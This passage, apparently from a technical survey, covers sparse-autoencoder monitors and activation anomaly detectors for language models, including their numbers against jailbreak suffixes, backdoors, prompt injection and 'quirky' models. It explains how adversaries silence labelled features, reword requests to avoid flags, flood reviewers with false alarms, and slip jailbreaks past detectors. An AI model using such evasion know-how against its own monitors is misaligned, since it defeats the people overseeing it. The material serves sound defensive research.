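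The third possible cause is that several features share one concept. Training pushes an SAE to use few features at once. If one feature stands for mathematics and another for algebra, the SAE can use one fewer by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. Researchers call this feature absorption. A monitor that reads the mathematics feature then misses algebra, and a small change of subject can move a text from one feature to the other. Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity. Their finding that larger SAEs have less sensitive features is consistent with absorption, because a larger SAE has room for more specific features.

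In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) try to reduce absorption by randomly replacing tokens during SAE training, so that the SAE cannot rely on words that usually occur together. They report less absorption, better probes and a smaller loss of performance on unfamiliar data, but these are all easier tests than an adversary who searches for the worst edit.

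Sparsity may also favour features tied to particular words, as Ma and colleagues show in a simplified model. They write the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that all such texts share, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies with the phrasing. It is spread at random over m other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is assumed to be perfect, with one feature for each direction. A sparsity penalty of λ then sets strengths below λ/2 to zero and reduces the rest by λ/2.

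Let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue loses 0.2 and keeps a strength of 0.8. With 100 other directions, each one typically has a size of about 0.1, which is below the cut-off. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the varying part's squared length that survives is, on average, at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

In this example, u is 2 and the limit is about 5%. With 400 directions, u is 4 and the limit is below 0.01%. The features then respond almost only to the cue, so they do not activate on a paraphrase that avoids it. Real SAEs are trained encoders and do not solve this idealised problem exactly, but the result suggests a reason for the failures under paraphrase.

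### An SAE inside the computation

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026) appears to point to the opposite conclusion. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal replace each activation at one layer with an existing SAE's reconstruction of it, so the later layers work from the reconstruction. They do not retrain the model.

They then measure how often the model answers harmful requests when an adversary appends a jailbreaking suffix. The main tests cover six models of 2 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and two automated methods for finding suffixes. When the adversary fitted the suffixes to the model under attack, the median success rate fell from 55.0% without the SAE to 19.05% with it for one method, and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the other.

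The individual results for the first method are less reassuring. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Model | Original model, suffix fitted to it | With SAE, no suffix | With SAE, suffix fitted to the original | With SAE, suffix fitted to the SAE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
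| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

On the two smaller Gemma models, much of the protection disappeared once the adversary took the SAE into account. On Gemma 2 9B, the adversary's success rate rose from 9.2% to 38.1%, still half the rate for the original model.

On the two Llama models, suffixes fitted to the SAE version did worse than suffixes fitted to the original, and worse than no suffix. An adversary with full access could use whichever of these worked best, so the true success rate is at least 26.1% for the 8B model and 18.1% for the 70B model. The low figures in the last column show that this search method worked poorly, and another might work better. Saiyed and colleagues ran longer searches on 50 prompts, but they report results only for suffixes carried over from one version of the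 model to the other.

The success rate of suffixes fitted to the original model depended heavily on the SAE's layer and number of active features. On Gemma 2 9B, they succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. With the SAE at layer 20, success rose from 0.9% with about 11 active features to 21.2% with about 310. On Qwen2.5 7B, an SAE at layer 7 stopped every such suffix, while one at layer 23 had no effect. Saiyed and colleagues favour intermediate layers because plain harmful requests succeeded more often with the SAE at some early and late layers. All these figures are for an adversary who did not take the SAE into account.

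The choice of SAE matters too. In the main test, one SAE at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B let through 22.5% of the suffixes fitted to the original model, while another at the same layer let through 0.5%.

### Why the two results can both be true

A monitoring SAE receives a copy of the activation, while the model keeps using the original. The monitor therefore loses any information the encoder discards, but the model still has it. In the earlier three-feature example, the monitor cannot distinguish the activation (3, 4) from (3.8, 3.4), but the model can, and it could use the difference to answer a harmful request.

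If the SAE is inside the computation, the later layers receive (2.7, 3.6) in both cases, so they can no longer act on a difference that the features do not show. An adversary has to cause the harmful answer through the features that remain, which is harder than changing the features while the model's behavior stays the same.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Li and colleagues count features that change, whatever the model then does, while Saiyed and colleagues count harmful answers. A feature labelled as harmful could be inactive in every successful attack without affecting Saiyed and colleagues' results. An attack might also fail because the reconstruction has made the model less able to write any useful answer, and that failure would not be evidence about whether the features' labels are accurate.

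The best settings may differ between inserting an SAE into the computation and monitoring its features. Fewer active features gave better protection when the SAE was inserted, but Tian and colleagues found that features are more sensitive in SAEs that keep more of them active. A developer could do both at once. That would remove the hidden difference between the two activations, but harmful content could still pass through features with innocent labels.

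### Relying on one named feature

How easily someone can silence a named feature depends on their access to the model and the SAE. Li and colleagues' search uses the internals of both, which are public for Gemma 2 and its published SAEs but unavailable to customers of a closed model. Keeping the SAE private helps only in part. When Li and colleagues tested their edits on a different model with a different SAE, the effect on the whole set of features was smaller, but roughly half of it remained even in the worst case.

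A user without this access can still try different wordings. Suppose a feature activates on 86% of the ways to phrase a request, about the average that Tian and colleagues found for the largest SAEs, and each attempt is independent. Then there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 15 versions doesn't activate it. But on average the feature would activate about six times before the first version that avoided it, so a developer who counts flags per account has a good chance of noticing the user first. Someone who can test wordings on their own copy of the model can do so without the developer seeing any flags.

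Before deploying a named feature, a developer can test it as Ma and colleagues did, on harmful requests that avoid the words usually associated with it and on harmless texts that contain them. Testing on harmless texts matters because an adversary can also activate features. This worked for more than half of the chosen features in the targeted tests, so an adversary could fill a reviewer's queue with false alarms.

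Watching many features makes the monitor less dependent on any one label, and attacks leave a common pattern. Saiyed and colleagues compared the strongest features of different jailbreak suffixes, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. But the adversary had fitted those suffixes to obtain harmful answers and had no reason to avoid the pattern. Also, in Li and colleagues' tests, a single token could replace more than 80% of the strongest features at the position they examined.

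Imitating a particular harmless text was harder. The three-token strings left nearly half of the strongest features different from those of the target text. A monitor that compares the whole activation with normal ones might detect the difference. Li and colleagues ran their searches on a single graphics processor and expect a closer match with more computing power.

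## How anomaly detectors score activations, and what they catch

An anomaly detector compares the whole activation with normal ones, so it does not depend on any one feature. The usual starting point is the Mahalanobis distance, and in published tests more elaborate scores have seldom beaten it by much.

### Computing a Mahalanobis distance

A developer runs the model on n harmless inputs and records one activation from each, always at the same layer and position. From these activations, x₁ to xₙ, the developer computes a mean and a covariance:

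μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The mean μ is the average activation. The covariance C is a square table with one row and one column for each entry of the activation. Its diagonal gives the variance of each entry, and the other cells show how pairs of entries vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is easier to read along the directions in which the normal data vary independently of one another. If x differs from the mean by cₖ along direction k, and the normal data have variance vₖ there, then

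D² = Σ cₖ² / vₖ

Each term is the square of how many standard deviations the activation is from the mean along one direction. Suppose there are two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 in the normal data. An activation 10 away from the mean along the wide direction has D = 1, which is ordinary, while one only 5 away along the narrow direction has D = 5, which is very unusual.

Small variances cause trouble because the formula divides by them. If the developer has fewer examples than the activation has entries, the examples do not vary in some directions, and the formula divides by zero. With more examples the variances are positive, but the developer will underestimate some of them, which inflates the distance of every new activation. The usual remedy, called regularisation, is to add a constant λ to each variance. For example, if the estimated variance is 0.0001, a deviation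 of 0.1 adds 100 to D². With λ = 0.01, it adds about 1.

The choice of λ matters most when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues, whose SAE monitor groups safe inputs into clusters, fitted a separate covariance to the reconstruction errors in each cluster. On the model Ministral 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.426 to 0.890 as they increased λ from 0.0001 to 1. When they fitted a single covariance to the activations in their whole training set, the smallest λ they tried worked best.

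To set the threshold, the developer scores harmless activations that weren't used in the fitting, because C fits its training examples too closely and makes their distances too small. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is the distance that 1% of these fresh activations exceed. A strict threshold needs a lot of data, because at an FPR of 0.01% only one in 10,000 harmless examples lies above it. A theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that, with m fresh examples, the true FPR exceeds the target by at most √(1.84/m) with 95% confidence. For 10,000 examples, that is 1.4 percentage points. This worst-case guarantee assumes that later harmless inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

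### Other descriptions of normal data

A single mean and covariance describe one cloud of points. If normal traffic consists of code and casual conversation, the activations may form two clouds with the mean in the empty space between them. An activation in that space would have a small Mahalanobis distance even though it resembles neither kind of traffic.

A Gaussian mixture describes several clouds, each with its own mean μₖ, covariance Cₖ and weight wₖ. The score is

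−log Σ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

where N is the height of the bell-shaped density of cloud k at the point x. The score is high when x is unlikely under every cloud. Fitting a full covariance to each cloud takes a lot of data, so developers often keep only the variances and ignore the correlations.

One-class methods learn a boundary around the normal data instead of estimating its density. In a one-class support vector machine, the developer sets the largest share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary, and the score measures how far outside it a new activation lies. The local outlier factor compares the density of stored normal activations around the new one with the density around its nearest neighbours, without fitting a boundary.

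Deep SVDD, one of the neural versions, trains a small network to map normal activations close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the score. It did badly in Chen and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.67 across six models.

### The cost of measuring every direction at once

A Mahalanobis detector adds up deviations in all directions, including many unrelated to harm. Random variation in those directions can hide a large deviation in the direction related to harm. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if ordinary activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve.

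With d dimensions, D² is then a sum of d independent squared deviations, each 1 on average. Its mean is d and its standard deviation is √(2d). For 4,096 dimensions, the mean is 4,096 and the 99th percentile is about 4,309. If harmful behaviour shifts the activation by δ standard deviations along a single direction, it adds δ² to D² on average, so an otherwise typical input reaches the 99th-percentile threshold when δ² = 213, or δ = 14.6.

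| | 4,096 dimensions | 20 dimensions | Probe along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average D² on normal data | 4,096 | 20 | – |
| 99th percentile of D² | 4,309 | 37.6 | – |
| Shift that flags a typical input, in standard deviations | 14.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 |

The probe in the last column measures activations only along the direction of the shift. Normal inputs exceed 2.3 standard deviations in that direction 1% of the time, so a shift of that size is enough to reach the threshold for a 1% FPR. If the shift is 4.2 standard deviations, the probe catches about 97% of harmful inputs at 1% FPR, and the detector with 20 dimensions catches about half. The detector with 4,096 dimensions catches 1.7%, barely more than the 1% of harmless inputs it flags.

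When the number of dimensions, d, is large, the shift needed for detection grows roughly with the fourth root of d, so it doubles when d rises sixteenfold. A developer who discards irrelevant directions can therefore detect considerably smaller shifts, but those directions are hard to identify without examples of harm.

The comparison favours the probe because someone has already found the right direction for it. The detector does better when the harmful behaviour shifts the activation slightly in every direction. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions is enough for the detector to flag a typical input, but it would hardly change the score of a probe that measures only one of them.

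A shift of 14.6 standard deviations can also be a small movement in absolute terms, if normal activations vary little in that direction. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports that the most informative anomalies appear in these low-variance directions. These are also the directions whose variance is hardest to estimate, and a large λ suppresses them.

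Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for SAE features, where most of the irrelevant directions are at zero on any one input. In their example, one feature separates safe from unsafe inputs perfectly, and D other features fire at random, equally often on both. Each of the others fires with probability 1/√D and strength D^(−1/8), so they become rarer and weaker as D grows. The AUROC of a detector that adds up deviations in all features still tends to 0.5. With D = 10,000, about 100 of the random features fire on each input, with a strength of about 0.32, and the AUROC is about 0.66. A detector that uses only the feature that fires most often on safe data, which here is the one that separates the inputs, has an AUROC of 1.

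In this example, the feature that fires most often is also the informative one, but this may not be true in real data. Removing features always makes the safe data easier to describe, but it can also remove the only features that change when the model does harm.

### Harmful responses from six models

Chen and colleagues tested how well detectors fitted to safe data recognise harmful responses from six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each response, so the detectors could judge a response only after the model had finished it. They had about 206,000 safe activations per model and used four fifths of them for fitting. The safe data covered mathematics, code and general instructions, as well as safe examples from two of the harm benchmarks and refusals of jailbreak attempts. Including the refusals makes the test fairer, because a detector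 can't succeed just by detecting an attack in the prompt.

The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model came from requests for harmful content, hateful language and eight attack methods. Chen and colleagues compared five existing unsupervised methods with two of their own. One measures the reconstruction error of an SAE adapted to each cluster. The other, simpler method uses only the 25 to 400 SAE features that fire most often on safe data, a selection they call a mask. It finds the cluster of safe inputs nearest to a new input, then adds up the differences between the new input's feature strengths and the cluster's averages.

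The table gives the results for the five larger models. Each column shows whichever unsupervised method did best on that measure, because the best method for AUROC is not always the best for recall.

| Model | AUROC, supervised probe | AUROC, best unsupervised | Recall at 5% FPR, supervised probe | Recall at 5% FPR, best unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96.4% | 69.4% |
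| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 90.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.942 | 95.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.925 | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 94.2% | 64.2% |

The probe missed between 4% and 10% of unsafe examples, while the best detectors missed between 27% and 54%, a wider gap than the modest differences in AUROC suggest. On Llama 3, the detector had the second-highest AUROC of the five but the lowest recall. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.937 would give a recall of about 70% at 5% FPR, but its actual recall was 46%. On GPT-oss, the same calculation gives about 65%, which is lower than the detector's actual recall. Recall estimated from AUROC can therefore be much too high or too low, so a developer has to measure recall at the threshold the monitor will use.

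Gaussian mixtures led on Qwen3 and GPT-oss, and the two SAE methods led on the other models by AUROC. Plain Mahalanobis distance came within 0.03 of the best AUROC on four of the five models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every unsupervised method had an AUROC below 0.80, while the probe reached 0.982. That model's activations contained the information needed to identify harmful responses, but those responses were not unusual enough to stand out without labels.

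The masks helped on two of the six models, much as the dimension example would suggest. Using all the SAE features instead of a selection lowered the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four. Averaged over the five larger models, Gaussian mixtures on the raw activations (0.903) did about as well as the masked detector (0.904). One likely reason is that harmful responses differ from safe ones in many ways, such as topic, tone and willingness to comply, and so shift the activation in many directions.

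Within a cluster, safe and unsafe inputs mostly activated the same features. Chen and colleagues listed the selected features that fired on more than half of the safe inputs in each cluster, made the same list for unsafe inputs, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The median ratio was at least 0.94 on every model. The unsafe inputs differed in how strongly those features fired. A monitor that checks whether a rarely used "danger" feature is active would miss most of this difference.

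These results are probably better than a developer could expect. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to compute. The masked detector's AUROC on Ministral was 0.914 with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100, and they have no explanation for the difference. The best number of features also varied by model. With 100 clusters, Qwen3 needed at least 200 features and fell below chance with 50, while GPT-oss did best with 50 and got worse with 200. A developer with only safe data would have no obvious way to choose the right settings. Chen and colleagues also set the 5% threshold on the same data they used to measure recall, so their figures don't include the error that comes from setting it in advance.

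### Harmless text of an unfamiliar kind

The safe test data in these experiments came from the same sources as the safe training data. Deployed models also receive kinds of harmless requests that are missing from the training data. Chen and colleagues simulated this by adding two new sources of harmless text to the test: a set of sentence-completion questions and ordinary conversations with a helpful assistant.

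The masked detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so a harmful example was more likely to score lower than a harmless one. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text, with more than 60% flagged on four models.

False alarms are unevenly spread even on familiar data, because distances are larger in some clusters than in others. On Llama 3, the threshold that flagged 5% of all safe inputs flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough data to compare, but more than half in seven others. If one of those seven corresponds to a legitimate use of the model, people who use it that way would have most of their conversations flagged.

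Chen and colleagues repaired the detector with labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, or roughly 3,100 and 540 examples. They replaced each score s in cluster c with

a_c · s + b_c

and chose a_c and b_c by logistic regression on the labelled examples, together with plentiful safe data of the familiar kind. In clusters with few labelled examples, they kept the two numbers close to values fitted to all the data. The adjustment has to differ between clusters, because rescaling all scores in the same way would leave their order, and hence the AUROC, unchanged.

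This raised the AUROC of both SAE methods to between 0.962 and 0.990, and the methods flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. The supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 on the same test. The masked detector improved to between 0.730 and 0.892 with labels for only about ten examples of each kind.

The repair works because harmful and unfamiliar harmless inputs fall into different clusters. On each model, between two and nine clusters held half of the unsafe examples, and between one and three others held half of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The offset b_c can therefore raise scores in clusters where known harm is common and lower them in clusters where unfamiliar harmless text is common. This makes the detector partly supervised. A new kind of harm that fell into a cluster with a lowered score would be harder to catch than before the repair. The test does not cover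 this case, because the labelled and unlabelled harm came from the same sources. Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors on their own to replace supervised systems, and other researchers have instead added anomaly scores to a safety classifier.

### Models trained to behave differently for different people

A detector might also flag when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks right, which is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The research group EleutherAI studied this with "quirky" models. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when the name came from another group, which included Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone doesn't always show which method the model used.

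The team fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. In an earlier version with only one name of each kind, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded by responding to the name itself. Using more names made detection harder on several datasets.

Plain Mahalanobis distance, combined across layers, had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral. The AUROC was at least 0.988 on most datasets, but the method did poorly on three, which covered science questions, text sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another.

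*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared Mistral with Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table shows the average AUROC over all the detectors it tested.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of five datasets) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
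| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the last three datasets, so there was no anomaly to detect. The science questions were also flawed, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, which made every hard question look unusual. The population dataset is the most informative comparison because both models learned the two behaviours there. Detectors worked well on Mistral but did no better than chance on Llama.

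### Why detection failed on Llama

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained most of the variation in the Mahalanobis detector's performance. It measures how far apart the average activations for the two groups of names are, compared with how much all the activations vary:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's activations had less separation than Mistral's. They also found that Llama gave its quirky answers with less confidence, but confidence in the output was only weakly related to separation inside the model.

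The dimension example predicts a change in roughly the same range. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, and the two groups are equally large and differ by a shift along one direction. S = 0.01 then corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.63, and S = 0.1 corresponds to about 20 standard deviations and an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the close match is partly luck. But the example shows that a shift of 6.4 standard deviations, which a probe aimed along the right direction would detect easily, can be nearly invisible to a detector that measures every direction.

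Computing S requires activations from both groups, so a developer who has never seen the abnormal behaviour can't use S to check whether a detector will work. How well the model learned the behaviours isn't a reliable guide either. Mistral barely learned the two behaviours for modular arithmetic, but the detectors still averaged 0.88 on that task. They may have responded to the group of names in the prompt rather than to how the model worked out its answer.

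A probe trained on the wrong distinction can perform worse than an anomaly detector, which targets no particular direction. Following the approach of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, EleutherAI trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would respond to the unreliable rule. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, compared with 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance. A probe detects smaller shifts than an anomaly detector only if the probe's direction is close to that of the shift.

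### Features meant to reflect the mechanism

Activations show what a model has computed at a given point, but not which parts of that computation affect its answer. The EleutherAI team therefore tried attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much the answer would change if one component's output were replaced, for instance by its average. They applied it to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and computed the same anomaly scores from the estimated effects.

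The new features brought no consistent gain. On Mistral, the best of them averaged 0.85, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. The new features did better on a few datasets where activations failed, such as the one that tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on sentiment for Llama. This suggests that they carry some separate information, but simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average.

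Changing how the activations were represented made even less difference. On Llama, Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Counting SAE features that never fired on the trusted set gave 0.737, as did computing Mahalanobis distance after a normalising flow, a trained function that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution. Across datasets and layers, the SAE count's performance correlated at 0.99 with that of plain Mahalanobis distance. The correlation was 0.97 for the local outlier factor, but only 0.60 for one of the attribution-based detectors. A developer would therefore gain little from running several activation-based detectors side by side, because they tend to fail on the same tasks.

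Access to a whole batch of unlabelled test data helped more. If many inputs are abnormal in the same way, they all shift in the same direction, and the batch varies more in that direction than normal data do. The quantum entropy score, adapted from earlier work on detecting poisoned training data, gives such directions more weight. It averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, where the more difficult datasets remained difficult. The method is better suited to searching past conversations than to judging a single one, and it works best when the abnormal cases resemble each other, as they do when a model follows one unreliable rule.

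As a side experiment, EleutherAI used the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images. The AUROC was about 0.8 for an ordinary image classifier and no better than chance for one made robust to such images. The team did not test whether an adversary could evade the detectors. They gave the work a lower priority after the results on Llama. Later researchers have looked for anomalies in how much trusted examples influence an output, an approach that does not depend on the distance between activations.

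### Backdoors, injected instructions and jailbreaks

Min and colleagues obtained better results on attacks. Their detector runs after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything. At each layer, it computes a Mahalanobis distance for the change that the layer makes to the last token's activation. They fit the detector to only 200 clean examples, far too few to estimate how thousands of entries vary together, so they use each entry's variance and ignore the correlations. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the scores of the 28 to 48 layers. They estimate its smaller covariance matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a form of regularisation with its strength calculated from the data.

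Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of four models, seven kinds of backdoor and two unwanted behaviours. On average, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs got past the detector on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 9.4% on Llama 3 8B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5 14B. The last two averages fall to 4.2% and 1.3% if one combination is excluded from each, in which about 77% of triggered inputs got through. In the excluded combinations, the model also showed the backdoored behaviour on clean inputs, so clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped. The method assumes that a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, and a defender who receives a model from someone else can't be sure of that.

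The detector also flagged many harmless inputs. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, but the actual averages ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. At those rates, a million harmless conversations would produce at least 125,000 false alarms. The low miss rates depend on this lenient threshold. A much stricter one would be hard to set reliably from 200 examples, because only two of them would lie above a threshold set for a 1% FPR.

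In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has been asked to process. The detector's success against these attacks depended partly on the surrounding material. It caught every injected text instruction, whether the model was working as an email assistant or answering questions about code. It also caught every malicious code snippet placed in an email, where code of any kind is unusual. When the snippets appeared among other code, its detection rate ranged from 43% on Llama 3 to 100% on Qwen2.5 14B.

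The detector flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character called DAN, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts with automatically generated suffixes. It also flagged harmful requests with no jailbreak, from 27% on Llama 3 to 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content better. The detector may also have flagged these requests only because they were unlike the 200 clean examples, in which case it would flag harmless requests on unusual subjects too.

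A detector that catches one set of jailbreaks may miss others. On Llama 3, Chen and colleagues' masked detector had an AUROC of 0.956 on their fixed set of attacks. They then ran another automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests per model. It succeeded on 49 requests with Llama 3 and 47 with Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none. This jailbreak was found by searching only for ways to stop the model from refusing, without using the anomaly score. Chen and colleagues expect an attacker who also tried to evade the detector to do at least as well, and they do not claim that it would withstand such an attack.

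## When the adversary changes the input: why detection is nearly as hard as classification

The main theoretical result on adversaries who search for an input that evades a detector comes from image classification. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, if computing time is unlimited, building a detector that withstands these adversaries is about as hard as building a classifier they can never fool.

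Researchers have had limited success building classifiers that small changes to an image can't fool, so many have tried to detect these adversarial images instead. Detection seemed easier because it only requires flagging an altered image, not identifying what it originally showed. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from ordinary data, so statistical tests can find them. Anomaly detection on activations relies on much the same assumption. Grosse and colleagues' test worked on sets of 10 to 100 inputs. They also trained a model with an extra output for adversarial inputs, which either detected more than 80% of them or forced the adversary to make changes over 150% larger.

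### A classifier that may reject its input

A classifier f gives every input a label, such as cat or dog. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also output ⊥, which means it rejects the input. Let x be an unaltered input with true label y, and let x̂ be the adversary's altered version. The size of the change, d(x, x̂), can be at most ε.

The robust risk of a classifier is the share of inputs that the adversary can get it to mislabel:

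R_adv(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

E is the average over inputs, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an input counts as a failure if any permitted change succeeds.

For a detector, rejecting an altered input also counts as a success:

R_det(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

The condition f(x) ≠ y counts rejecting an unaltered input as an error. Without it, a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk.

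### From a detector to a slow classifier

Tramèr's theorem starts from a detector that makes errors on a share α of unaltered inputs and has a robust risk of β at distance ε. It gives a recipe for a classifier without a reject option that makes errors on at most α of unaltered inputs and has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The recipe has three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
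2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and output the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an input x on which the detector is robust, and let the adversary change it by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

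d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to ε and accepts x′, so it must also label x′ correctly. The classifier therefore outputs y in every case, and it can fail only on inputs where the detector also fails.

A numerical example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the only unaltered inputs are 10, which is a cat, and 20, which is a dog. A detector that accepts only these two numbers is robust at distance 9, because no change of 9 or less turns one into the other. The recipe then gives a classifier that is robust at distance 4.5. If the adversary moves the cat from 10 to 14, the classifier searches from 9.5 to 18.5 and finds only the cat. If the adversary moves it to 16, the classifier searches from 11.5 to 20.5 and finds only the dog, so it gives the wrong label even though the detector still rejects 16.

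Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips two digits of 000, the receiver gets 011 and detects the error because 011 is not a valid message. But 011 is closer to 111 than to 000, so a receiver who picks the nearest valid message reads it as 1. The code can detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's comparison, unaltered inputs are the valid messages and the adversary's change is the noise.

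The proof applies to any detector that accepts or rejects each input, whether it reads pixels, activations, SAE features or a combination of them.

### From a classifier to a slow detector

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Given a classifier with a robust risk of β at distance ε/2, Tramèr builds a detector with a robust risk of at most β at distance ε. The detector searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently from x̂. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

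Suppose the adversary changes x by up to ε to produce x̂, and this detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x.

A classifier built from a detector makes no more errors on unaltered inputs than the detector did. But a detector built from a classifier rejects every unaltered input near a boundary between labels, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. In a monitor, these rejections would be false alarms.

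### The 90% example and the current record

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph consists of colour values from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by up to 8. The first claim is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second is that a system that may reject inputs has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2022, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted the first claim. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored, even though the second sounds more modest.

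The record has risen since. In May 2026, the best robust accuracy in the *RobustBench* table, maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, was 73.71% for changes of up to 8/255. The model with that score, published in 2024, labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. The table has no column for 4/255, but accuracy can only fall as larger changes are allowed, so the model's accuracy at 4/255 lies between 73.71% and 93.68%. The midpoint is about 84%. The same calculation for one of the stronger 2021 models gives 76%, a little below the 79% that Tramèr cites. The claimed 90% would therefore probably still beat the record, but by about half as much as in 2022.

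A stronger attack can lower these records. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks that model second, at 73.10%. RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks designed for a particular model, which may explain the difference.

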